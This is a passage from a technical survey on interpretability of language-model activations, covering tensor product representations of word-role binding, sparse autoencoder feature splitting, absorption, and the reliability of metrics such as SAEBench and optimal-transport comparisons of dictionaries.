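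$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the subject is the actor and the object is the chef. With the second code, the same two multiplications return the chef as subject and the actor as object.

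The cosine between two bound pairs, $f \otimes r$ and $f' \otimes r'$, is the cosine between the fillers times the cosine between the roles. *Actor as subject* and *actor as object* have the same filler, so their cosine is that of the two role vectors, which is 0.95 in this example. If the roles were perpendicular, the two directions for the actor would be perpendicular too.

In a real model, the activation vector need not look like a table of products. Zhang and McCoy assume that a further matrix $W$ turns the table into an activation vector, together with a constant offset. Multiplying out $W(f \otimes r)$ shows that each role then amounts to its own matrix $A_r$ acting on the filler, so

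$$W(f \otimes r) = A_r f .$$

This is the additive scheme of Wattenberg and Viégas again. In this form, tensor product representations predict one direction for each filler in each role, not one for every pair of concepts. The formula describes the structure of the vectors without requiring the network to compute a tensor product, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* explicitly does not claim that the network computes one.

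### Fitting the formula to six models

Zhang and McCoy used every possible combination of their occupations and verbs, which makes 29,645 sentences. They described each sentence by three pairs of filler and role: (actor, subject), (see, verb) and (chef, object). A *tensor product encoder* then computes

$$\hat{x} = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b ,$$

where vec writes the table out as one long vector. It never reads the sentence, only the three labelled pairs. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to the activation vector that the real model produces. The words "the" and "will" are the same in every sentence, so the offset $b$ can account for them.

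The targets were whole-sentence vectors for the three embedding models and the last-layer vector at the full stop for the three language models. Each score below is the share of variance the formula explains on sentences outside its training set.

| Model | Type | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding | 94% |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 92% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 90% |
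| GPT-OSS-20B | language | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | language | 71% |
| OLMo-2-13B | language | 64% |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is weaker for the language models because nobody trained them to summarise a sentence at its full stop. The sentences differ only in three words, so those words determine everything that varies in the vector. Unless the fitting procedure failed to find the best fit, the missing 26% to 36% must therefore depend on combinations of the words, such as how "teach" and "student" go together, which a sum with one fixed vector per pair cannot express.

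Explained variance is an imperfect measure of whether the formula captures what a network's decoder needs. Zhang and McCoy also fitted the formula to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. For one network that reverses them, the formula explained only 83% of the variance, but the decoder produced every sequence correctly when given the formula's output in place of the network's own vector.

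A high score could also be misleading if most of the variance concerns which words are present rather than their roles. In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations* (2019), for example, McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor products to four sentence encoders and found that a bag of words, which ignores order, did almost as well. The new fits, however, do seem to capture roles. Zhang and McCoy used the fitted encoder to construct classifiers that identify the subject or the object, with no separate training. These picked the right noun out of 77 in 90% to 92% of sentences for ModernBERT and in at least 98% for EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-8B. A bag of words would be right only about half the time, because it cannot tell which of the two nouns is the subject.

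### From the encoder to a dictionary

The same formula yields a sparse autoencoder. To detect *actor as subject* in an activation vector $x$, Zhang and McCoy proceed in three steps:

- subtract the offset and approximately undo $W$, which recovers an estimate $\hat{E}$ of the table of products
- multiply $\hat{E}$ by the unbinding vector for the subject role, which gives an estimate of the subject's filler vector
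- take the inner product of that estimate with the vector for "actor".

Every step is linear apart from the constant, so together they reduce to one set of encoder weights and one offset. Adding a ReLU makes this an ordinary latent,

$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_{\text{actor}} \cdot \hat{E}\, u_{\text{subject}}\big).$$

In the two-dimensional example, this latent's activation is 1 for "the actor will see the chef" and 0 for the reverse sentence. Repeating the construction for each pair gives 159 latents: 77 for subjects, 77 for objects and 5 for verbs. Three of them should be clearly active on any sentence. The decoder is the pseudoinverse of the encoder, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square. Zhang and McCoy report that these constructed dictionaries reconstruct the activations almost as well as trained ones.

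The encoder and decoder directions of such a latent can differ noticeably. The encoder uses the unbinding vector, which must filter out the other roles, while the decoder restores the role vector itself. For *actor as subject* in the example, the two directions have a cosine of only 0.32 because the subject and object vectors are so similar.

The derivation shows that a dictionary with one latent per pair describes the activations well if they have tensor product structure, but not that training finds this dictionary. A penalty on activations might favour latents for common subject-verb combinations, and a narrow dictionary might merge roles.

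### Pairs that the encoder never saw

The close fit tests whether the vector is a sum with one part for each pair, but it does not yet show that *actor as subject* and *actor as object* share anything. Zhang and McCoy's filler vectors have 128 or 256 entries, and there are only 82 different words, so all the filler vectors can be linearly independent. $W$ can then map each pair to any direction, which means the formula could reproduce 159 unrelated directions just as closely as related ones.

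To test for shared structure, researchers have to leave some filler-role pairs out of the encoder's training. If the model builds *scientist as subject* and *scientist as object* from the same filler vector, examples of "scientist" as an object make its missing direction as a subject predictable. Those examples don't help predict it if the model represents *scientist as subject* as a separate unit.

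Zhang and McCoy left out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. On sentences with at least one of these nouns in its left-out role, the formula still explained 95% of the variance on average, compared with 97% on other new sentences. Both figures are higher than in the main fit, for no obvious reason. This is good evidence that nouns keep something in common across roles, but Zhang and McCoy ran the test only on the three embedding models.

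*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* provides the corresponding evidence for language models. Researchers fitted the formula to the full stops after lists of five nouns and after sentences with two clauses, in seven models, leaving out some pairs of word and position. They then checked how often a decoder could reconstruct the exact text from the formula's vector. With three unseen pairs, matching the leftover words to the leftover positions at random would succeed one time in six. The formula did substantially better in all seven models.

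The researchers also tested the method on artificial models whose internal structure they knew. The method generalised to unseen pairs when the model combined fillers and roles systematically, and failed when the model gave each pair an unrelated code. The result is therefore hard to explain if every pair is a separate atom, though a model could still have some atomic pairs in addition to the systematic ones.

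The formula was fitted without the missing pairs, but the language models' training text presumably included all of these nouns in both roles many times. A model could have learned related directions for combinations that were common in its training text and still fail on a word in an unfamiliar role. The researchers raise this possibility because neural networks often do poorly when a familiar word appears in a new position.

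### What a flat list leaves out

If the binding view is right, a latent for *actor as subject* is faithful to the activation vector, because the vector at the full stop contains a separate part for that pairing. But a list of 154 latents doesn't record that two concern the same actor, or that 77 concern the same role.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a case where the relations are known. This small transformer learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million game transcripts. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes can read the whole board from its activations. This takes 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states (empty, current player's piece or opponent's piece) of each of the 64 squares.

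Lee and colleagues trained a probe that instead learns one vector per square, one vector per state and a shared map from the activations. It also reached 99% accuracy. The square vectors formed a curved surface that followed the rows and columns of the board. The main axis of the state vectors separated empty from occupied squares, and the next separated one player's pieces from the other's. The 192 separate directions contain the same information, and Lee and colleagues could recover them almost exactly from the new probe. However, a plain list of those directions doesn't show when two of them concern neighbouring squares.

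The Othello result is less compelling as evidence that the model itself shares parts. The factored probe has 56,582 parameters and the linear probes have 98,304, but much of that difference comes from redundancy in the linear probes. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect its answer, so two directions per square are enough. These need 65,536 parameters without any sharing, and the factored probe has only about 14% fewer. The orderly arrangement of the squares is better evidence than the parameter count.

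The binding view differs from the by-product view mainly at tokens whose activations represent several nouns. If every latent responded identically to both sentences, the dictionary would give them the same reconstruction. In the two-dimensional example, the best shared reconstruction is halfway between the two codes and leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each. Lowering the sparsity penalty or raising $k$ would not reduce this error. Latents that distinguish the sentences should therefore remain at the full stop when the sparsity setting is relaxed, whereas by-products of a tight setting should disappear.

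However, a role-neutral latent would not be evidence against binding. In the example, a latent halfway between the actor's representations in its two roles leaves a squared error of only 0.25, compared with a squared length of 5 when the actor is the subject and 2 when it is the object. A narrow dictionary could reasonably use that one latent for both roles, even though the model binds the actor to its role.

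The atomic view is also compatible with 154 directions, but it doesn't explain why unseen pairs should be predictable. Zhang and McCoy's other objection, that English would need far too many such atoms, is less decisive. With 50,000 words and 100 positions, there would be 5 million pairs, fewer than the number of latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The number becomes unmanageable only if positions can nest inside one another, as they do in relative clauses.

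The binding view also does not provide the canonical units that Leask and colleagues looked for. Rotating all the filler vectors and reversing the rotation in $W$ leaves every activation unchanged, so the vectors for "actor" and *subject* are not unique, and only the relations between the bound pairs can be tested.

### Roles chosen by hand

In all these language experiments, the researchers specified the roles in advance so that they could study *how* a model represents structure without also having to discover *what* it represents. A good fit therefore shows only that the chosen roles are detailed enough. If the model distinguished fewer roles than the researchers supplied, the formula could give two roles the same effect and fit just as well.

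Zhang and McCoy's sentences also follow a single template, so the subject is always the second word, the first noun and the agent. Their encoder would fit equally well if the role they call "subject" were "second word". *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* gives some reason to suspect that the role is positional at the full stop. The researchers used sentences with varied syntax, including passives and subordinate clauses, to compare roles based on a word's place in the syntactic structure with roles based on its distance from each end of the sentence. The distance-based roles fitted the representations at the full stop substantially better in all seven models. A latent there that looks like *actor as subject* in simple sentences may be closer to *actor as second word*.

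The formula also treats each pair as either present or absent, and it assumes that models use a fixed set of roles. Some models may instead link words through arbitrary identifiers that change from one text to the next. In that case, no fixed direction would stand for the subject.

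## How feature splitting and polysemanticity are measured

The four views differ on how often concepts split, when the splits disappear and what the parts have in common. Comparing the views requires a way to detect splits, and researchers use several. Some methods match the latents of one dictionary with those of another, and others check latents against human-labelled examples, but none takes roles into account.

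### Matching latents by direction

The simplest method matches each latent in a wide dictionary to its nearest neighbour in a narrower one, using the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Bussmann and Leask used this method before stitching. When several wide latents share a nearest neighbour, they may have split from it. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the method to trace how latents for scientific topics became more specific as dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 9,216 latents. They trained the dictionaries on embeddings of over 420,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts.

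Every latent has a nearest neighbour, even if the two are unrelated, so the method needs a threshold. Any threshold will miss some splits. For example, if the general latent has direction $a$, and the specific latent combines $a$ with a perpendicular part that is $s$ times as strong, their cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. For $s = 2$, this is 0.45, well below the usual threshold of 0.7.

A latent's direction also doesn't show when it is active. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that similarity of direction and similarity of activation can vary independently, even when reconstruction is perfect. In one example, two latents with the same direction represent a single feature that varies in strength. One is active at strengths up to 2 and the other above 2, so they are never active together. In another example, two perpendicular directions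 are always present at equal strength, so their latents have a cosine similarity of 0 but identical activations.

Researchers can instead use activation coverage, the share of a specific latent's active inputs on which a more general latent is also active. *Tree SAE* shows that high coverage can link unrelated latents. A latent for times such as "today" and "morning" covered a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words. Another latent with no clear meaning was active on 20% of tokens and covered most of the interpretable latents in its dictionary. The proposed remedy is to train a probe for the specific latent's concept and require both latents' decoder directions to align with the probe. Absorption causes the opposite error. The general latent is inactive on inputs where the specific latent is active, so a related pair can fail the coverage test.

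### Counting splits with a sparse probe

If people can label every example of a concept, researchers can count its latents more directly. Chanin and colleagues do this with a *k-sparse probe*, a classifier that uses only $k$ latents. They first train a classifier on all the latents with an L1 penalty, keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights and train a new classifier on those alone. They score it by F1, which combines precision $P$ (how many of the cases it marks are correct) with recall $R$ (how many of the correct cases it finds):

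$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

They then increase $k$ by one and count the added latent as part of a split if F1 rises by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold after looking at cases such as the separate latents for uppercase "L" and lowercase "l", where F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

Suppose two latents are active only on "actor", one in 70% of the cases and the other in the remaining 30%. The first alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7, so its F1 is 0.82. Adding the second raises F1 to 1, an increase of 0.18, which is well above the threshold.

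The test misses very uneven splits. If the second latent covers only 5% of the cases, F1 rises from 0.974 to 1, which is less than the 0.03 needed to count as a split. The test also misses very fine splits. With 100 latents that each cover 1% of the cases, the first has an F1 of 0.020 and the first two together 0.039, so even the first rise is below 0.03. Bricken and colleagues described roughly this situation for "the", so the test might not find a split there.

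A general latent can also cause the test to miss a split. If a dictionary has a role-neutral latent for "actor" alongside two role-specific ones, the role-neutral latent already identifies every case, so adding the others cannot raise F1. When the test does find a split, the score does not show whether the latents divide the concept by role, topic or capitalisation.

### Two versions of the absorption rate

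To calculate the original absorption rate, Chanin and colleagues take, for each letter, up to 200 words that their first-letter probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the first-letter latents. For each word, they estimate how switching off each latent would change the model's preference for the correct letter, defined as that letter's score minus the average score of the others. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the second-largest effect. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

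Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced the ablation, which fails in late layers, with a calculation that works at any layer and also counts partial absorption. The calculation does not test whether the language model uses the information in the absorbing latent. SAEBench is a suite of eight tests that has become the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Its absorption test first uses the sparse-probe method to find the main latents for a letter. It then measures how much each latent adds to the reconstruction along the probe direction $p$, a vector of length one. If the main latents together add less than the activation vector itself contains, $x \cdot p$, the word's score is

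$$\frac{\sum_{\text{other}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{other}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p}.$$

Other latents count only if their contribution is positive. All remaining words score 0, and the final result is the average over the words the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the activation vector for "short" has $x \cdot p = 10$. If the main S-latent contributes 2 and the "short" latent contributes 6, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. The original method would have ignored this word because the main latent is still weakly active.

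The new score can also be too high. In the published settings, every other latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, however slight its overlap with the probe. Suppose the main latent contributes 8 out of a total of 10, and dozens of unrelated active latents make positive contributions that sum to 3 and negative ones that sum to −1. The score is 3/11, or 0.27, although no specific latent has taken over the word. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses stricter settings, with at most three absorbing latents and a minimum cosine of 0.1. It reports full absorption separately, for words on which the main latents are inactive and one other latent accounts for at least 40% of $x \cdot p$. Absorption figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the settings match.

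### What SAEBench found, and how noisy it is

Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 dictionaries with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, which they trained with seven methods on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. For Gemma-2-2B, wider dictionaries had more absorption with every method, though the increase was minor for Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific latents at several nested widths. Absorption was lower when more latents were active. These Gemma-2-2B results agree with those of Chanin and colleagues. The patterns for Pythia-160M were substantially different, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to that model's weaker representation of things like spelling.

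Several other tests in the suite bear on whether a latent stands for one concept:

- *Sparse probing* measures how accurately the best single latent, or the best few, can classify texts by language, profession, sentiment and so on.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the latents most relevant to one class and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work.
- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on, say, gender when it should identify professions. Removing the latents for gender should correct it.
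- *RAVEL* swaps latents between two entities to change one fact about an entity and leave the rest alone, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French.

The remaining tests cover reconstruction, the removal of dangerous knowledge and automated explanations.

Chanin (2026) audited six of these measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The first check scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. In sparse probing with one latent, two dictionaries would have to differ by about 0.035 in accuracy before a single comparison could be trusted. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five reduced this threshold to 0.004. The second check used four similar variants of one design, each trained from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants more clearly than chance, and four of those seven were simple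 reconstruction measures.

Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal did worst. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as training progressed, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Leask and colleagues used a test much like targeted probe perturbation when they found that wider dictionaries kept concepts less separate, so that finding is weaker than it seemed. Chanin left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than measuring overall quality, so how noisy it is remains unknown.

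### Optimal transport between dictionaries

In November 2026, Suvorikova and colleagues published a method that needs no labels and allows one latent to correspond to several. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible. Here the quantity is activation energy, and the places are the latents of two dictionaries.

The energy of a latent is the average of its squared activation, $E[f_j^2]$, when its decoder direction has length one. Dividing by the total for its dictionary gives each latent a share, $a_j$ in the first dictionary and $b_k$ in the second. The similarity of two latents is

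$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{E[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{E[f_j^2]\,E[f_k^2]}},$$

which is 1 if their activations are proportional on every input and 0 if they are never active together. The cost of moving energy between them is $c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho_{jk})$, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

A transport plan is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{jk}$ is the amount that moves from latent $j$ to latent $k$. Its rows must add up to the shares $a_j$ and its columns to the shares $b_k$. The method chooses the plan that minimises

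$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a b^T).$$

The second term, weighted by $\varepsilon$, favors plans that spread energy more evenly. It also makes the plan unique and easy to compute. The total cost measures how far apart the dictionaries are, and $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the fraction of latent $j$'s energy that goes to latent $k$.

Their formula for splitting covers an ideal case. A general latent in one dictionary has activation $z$. The other dictionary divides the same inputs among several latents with the same decoder direction, each with activation $z$ on its own part and 0 elsewhere. If part $i$ has a share $q_i$ of the energy, the plan must send exactly $q_i$ of the general latent to it, and their similarity is $\sqrt{q_i}$. Consider a role-neutral "actor" latent whose energy divides 70 to 30 between subject and object:

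| Latent in the other dictionary | Share of energy | Similarity to "actor" | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *actor as subject* | 70% | $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$ | 0.33 |
| *actor as object* | 30% | $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$ | 0.90 |

The average transport cost is 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 0.50, so even a clean split that loses no information scores a quarter of the way up the scale. A method that matches latents only when their similarity exceeds 0.7 would pair "actor" with *actor as subject* and treat *actor as object* as new. The transport plan keeps both connections and gives their proportions.

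Energy depends on how strong activations are as well as how often they occur. If the actor is subject and object equally often but activations are about 1.5 times as strong for subjects, the energy still divides roughly 70 to 30. The exact result also depends on leaving out all other latents, which would compete for the same energy in a full dictionary.

Absorption has a similar formula. If a specific latent takes over a fraction $\varphi$ of a general latent's energy, the plan without the second term moves exactly $\varphi$ of the general latent to it. With $\varphi = 0.05$, the general latents in the two dictionaries have a similarity of 0.97, so a simple matching would not detect the absorption, but the plan still shows the missing 5%.

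The experiments compared dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, so they did not test splitting between widths. For TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories, the researchers trained five top-k dictionaries with 64 latents each. The average cost between pairs was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families. These costs include some spreading from the second term, so even comparing a dictionary with itself gives a cost above zero. The difference between topics is small but consistent, since all 190 pairs among 20 seeds had a higher cost on family stories. About 64% of the difference came from a shift in which latents carried the energy, and the rest from changes in how similar their activations were.

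A yes-or-no match can mislead because one latent may correspond almost entirely to another that corresponds only partly to it. In one pair, both latents responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, the plan sent 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's energy.

The topic difference did not carry over to larger models. With ten seeds and 3,072 latents, the intervals for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M all included zero. Across all six combinations of these models with widths of 3,072 and 6,144, the lowest-energy latents, which contribute little to the reconstruction and together held about 10% of the total energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the measured disagreement between seeds. The highest-energy latents, which together held half of the energy, accounted for only 16% to 29%.

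### Words with several meanings

Polysemanticity is harder to measure because it requires deciding which of a latent's inputs belong to the same concept. One approach uses words with more than one meaning. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,112 pairs of short contexts that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both contexts in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. They then found the latent most active on the word in each context. The two contexts should have the same most active latent if the meanings match, and different ones if they do not.

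A dictionary that chose its most active latent at random would be right about half the time. On layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, accuracy rose from 60% for a dictionary 8 times as wide as the activation vector to 67% at 64 times, then slipped to 66% at 128 times. Published dictionaries for three models did no better:

| Model | Accuracy | Same latent when meanings match | Different latent when meanings differ |
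|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66% | 94% | 38% |
| Pythia 70M | 51% | 72% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 74% | 30% |

In most pairs of contexts where a word had different meanings, the same latent was the most active in both. That latent may represent the word itself, while weaker latents that the test doesn't measure represent its meaning. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active latent sometimes reflects something unrelated to meaning. The low scores therefore don't show that these dictionaries fail to separate the meanings.

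They also found that plain ReLU dictionaries scored higher than JumpReLU and top-k ones, and concluded that a better balance of reconstruction and sparsity does not necessarily produce more monosemantic latents. However, their ReLU dictionary averaged 531 active latents per 768-dimensional activation vector, and their top-k dictionaries had between 96 and 384. These codes are much denser than those researchers normally try to interpret.

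The answers also depend on how lexicographers divide a word's meanings. The dataset treats "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth" as using "space" in the same sense. A sparse autoencoder with separate latents for clearings and gaps would lose a point on this pair, although each latent might be monosemantic.

### Automated explanations

Another approach tests whether a short description can predict when a latent is active. One language model reads texts that activate the latent and writes an explanation. A second model, given only the explanation, predicts which new texts will activate the latent. A latent that responds to several unrelated things should be hard to describe, so the second model's predictions should be poor.

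In the version by Karvonen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judges whether each of 14 passages activates a given latent. Four are chosen because they do, and ten are chosen at random. The score is the share of correct answers. Few random passages will activate a sparse latent, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 10 out of 14, or 71%. Chanin reports an average of 84% for a Gemma Scope dictionary, only 13 points above that baseline. O'Neill and colleagues avoid the problem by using three active and three inactive abstracts and correlating the judge's confidence with whether each abstract activates the latent. Their median correlations were 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy.

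Scores generally rose with dictionary width in SAEBench, whereas O'Neill and colleagues found higher correlations with fewer latents, perhaps because coarse topics are easier to describe. These results may not conflict, because SAEBench used activations at tokens, O'Neill and colleagues used embeddings of whole abstracts, and the two studies scored explanations differently. The wider dictionaries in SAEBench also had more absorption, which the score does not measure. An explanation such as "the word *short*" can be accurate even though the latent has also absorbed the first-letter feature.

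*AbsTopK* (2025) ran other SAEBench tests but omitted automated explanation scores because of doubts about their reliability. Chanin's audit could not check these scores against a known answer because its artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

### Scores based on human labels

Another way to score monosemanticity is to compare a latent directly with a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the set of inputs that activate the latent with the set that people have labeled with the concept. The F1 score is higher when the two sets overlap more closely.

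Under this definition, whether a latent counts as polysemantic depends on the available labels. Suppose a latent is active on "actor", "dancer" and "singer", which occur equally often. If the labels are individual occupations, the latent is active on every actor, but only a third of its active inputs are actors, so its F1 for "actor" is 0.5. Its F1 is the same for the other two labels, so it looks polysemantic. Adding the label "performer" raises its best score to 1 without changing the latent. Zhang and colleagues point out that models may also have concepts that people have no word for, and a latent for one of those would look polysemantic whatever labels people chose.

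They also match a concept with combinations of latents, by taking only the inputs on which all the latents in a combination are active. This matters for roles because a role-neutral latent for "actor" and a latent for subjects of any kind would each match *actor as subject* poorly, but together they identify it exactly at the noun's own token. Someone who tested only single latents would conclude that the dictionary does not represent the combination.

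### Why these measures can miss roles

Suppose a dictionary contains two echo latents, one for the actor as subject and one for the actor as object. If the model relates their directions by a random rotation, the cosine between them is close to 0. They are also never active together at the noun's own token, because one occurrence of "actor" is not both subject and object. Their activation similarity is therefore 0 and their transport cost is 2, the maximum, so the two latents appear unrelated on both measures.

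Comparing the latents' effects on the model's output does not help either. Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity by how the output changes when each latent is removed. Removing an inactive latent changes nothing, so two latents that are never active together have a causal similarity of 0, even if both make the same next word more likely.

At the full stop, the two latents can be active together, but this barely helps. Zhang and McCoy's sentences combine 77 possible subjects with 77 possible objects, including the same noun twice. If activations are 0 or 1, the similarity between *actor as subject* and *actor as object* is 1/77, or 0.013. The similarity between *actor as subject* and *chef as object* is also 1/77, so the activations don't show that only the first pair shares an occupation.

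A comparison with another dictionary can reveal the connection if that dictionary has a role-neutral latent for "actor". The transport plan would then divide that latent's energy between the two roles, as in the 70-to-30 example. If the second dictionary also has only role-specific latents, the comparison cannot reveal the connection.

Measures based on meaning have the opposite weakness. An automated explanation would probably describe both latents as "the word *actor*", which connects them but omits the role. The explanation could still get a perfect score, because random passages seldom contain the word in its other role. The test with ambiguous words would even penalise the split, because it counts a change in the most active latent as an error when "actor" means the same in two contexts but is the subject of one and the object of the other.

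### A table of nouns and roles

A direct test has to vary the noun and the role separately. The smallest version measures a latent's average activation at the noun's token for each of the four combinations of two nouns and two roles. The activations below are hypothetical.

| Latent | actor, subject | actor, object | chef, subject | chef, object | Noun effect | Role effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
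| Role-neutral "actor" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Role-only *subject* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Role-specific *actor as subject* | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Actor", stronger as subject | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The noun effect is the average activation for "actor" minus the average for "chef". The role effect is the average for subjects minus the average for objects. The interaction is the subject average minus the object average for "actor", minus the same difference for "chef". It is zero when role changes the average activation by the same amount for both nouns.

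The actor's two cases alone cannot distinguish the second row from the third, because both latents are active when the actor is the subject and inactive when it is the object. Only the chef's cases show that the second latent responds to subjects in general. Similarly, comparing the nouns only as subjects would show no difference between the first row and the third. Latents may not fall neatly into one class, as the last row shows, so any count of role-specific latents depends on a threshold for the interaction.

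A real test would also need passives and other sentence types, to distinguish a latent for subjects from one for agents or first nouns. It would need more nouns and verbs too, since a latent might respond to one particular phrase.

Even a large interaction would not prove that the model binds nouns to roles, because the encoder's threshold alone can create an interaction from a plain sum. For example, the model might only add a noun feature for the actor and a role feature for the subject, each contributing 2 to a latent's input. With an offset of −2, the input is 2 for the actor as subject, 0 for the actor as object, 0 for the chef as subject and −2 for the chef as object. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, which produces the role-specific row.

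## Whether trained dictionaries give an entity different latents in different roles

To test a noun in different roles, researchers have to choose a token at which to read the latents. In a left-to-right language model, this choice determines which roles can affect the latents. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) explains that attention in the Pythia models gives each token information only from itself and the tokens to its left.

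Compare "the actor will see the chef" with "the actor will be seen by the chef". The sentences are identical up to "will", so the activation vector at "actor" is the same in both at every layer, and any dictionary gives it the same latents. The actor is the agent in one sentence and the patient in the other, but no latent at that token can reflect this. The difference can only appear at later tokens. (Some embedding models, such as ModernBERT, read in both directions, so they do not have this limit.)

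### What can differ at the noun

Other pairs of sentences do allow a difference at "actor" itself:

| Pair of sentences | What differs at "actor" |
|---|---|
| the actor will see the chef / the actor will be seen by the chef | nothing |
| the actor will see the chef / the chef will see the actor | order of the nouns, grammatical role and semantic role |
| the chef will see the actor / the chef will be seen by the actor | grammatical role and semantic role |
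| the chef will see the actor / the chef whom the actor will see | grammatical role and semantic role |

The second pair doesn't separate role from word order. In the last two pairs, "actor" is always the second noun, so the order of the nouns cannot explain a difference, but the words just before "actor" still can. For example, a latent for nouns that follow "by the" would look like a latent for agents.

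Makelov and colleagues faced the same limit with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". At "Mary" and the first "John", the model has not yet reached the repeated name that identifies the giver, so they did not look for subject or indirect-object latents at those two tokens. They only asked whether latents there depended on the name, on whether it came first or second, or on both.

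### The dictionaries for 77 occupations

Zhang and McCoy avoided the problem by using vectors that summarise a whole sentence. Besides deriving role-specific latents from their formula, they trained ordinary top-k dictionaries on the same vectors from the six models, using 23,717 of their sentences, all with the same template. They checked the latents against 159 known concepts, the word-role pairs that occur in these sentences.

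Their measure, feature quality, is the probability that a latent is more active on a random sentence with its concept than on a random sentence without it, with ties counting as half. The latents in a top-k dictionary have no preassigned concepts, so they assigned each latent the concept it fitted best on the training sentences and scored it on new ones. The figures below are averages over all latents in a dictionary.

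| Model | Latents | Active latents ($k$) | Feature quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 1,024 | 8 | 72.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 1,024 | 8 | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 64 | 94.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 2,048 | 128 | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,024 | 128 | 97.9% |

Scores above 90% for concepts like *actor as subject* do not necessarily show that latents are role-specific. Zhang and McCoy used every test sentence without the concept for comparison, and hardly any of those mention an actor, so a latent that responds to actors in any role could also score highly.

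Consider a latent that responds equally to the actor in either role. Among sentences whose subject is not the actor, only about 1 in 77 has the actor as object. The latent ties with *actor as subject* on those and wins on all the rest, so its score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{77} \approx 99.4\% .$$

A role-neutral latent would therefore score higher than the average latent in any of the six dictionaries. It would also get a role-specific label, because the assignment has no label for "actor" in general. Even a latent that was always *more* active for the actor as object would score 98.7% on *actor as subject*.

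Results for dictionaries that are role-specific by design confirm that the score cannot be used to distinguish role-specific latents from role-neutral ones. Zhang and McCoy trained supervised dictionaries, in which each of 159 latents is assigned a concept in advance, and scored them along with the dictionaries they constructed from their formula. A dictionary with one role-neutral latent per noun would have scored higher than the supervised dictionary for EmbeddingGemma (97.3%) and the constructed dictionaries for Qwen3-8B (94.9%) and OLMo-2-13B (99.3%).

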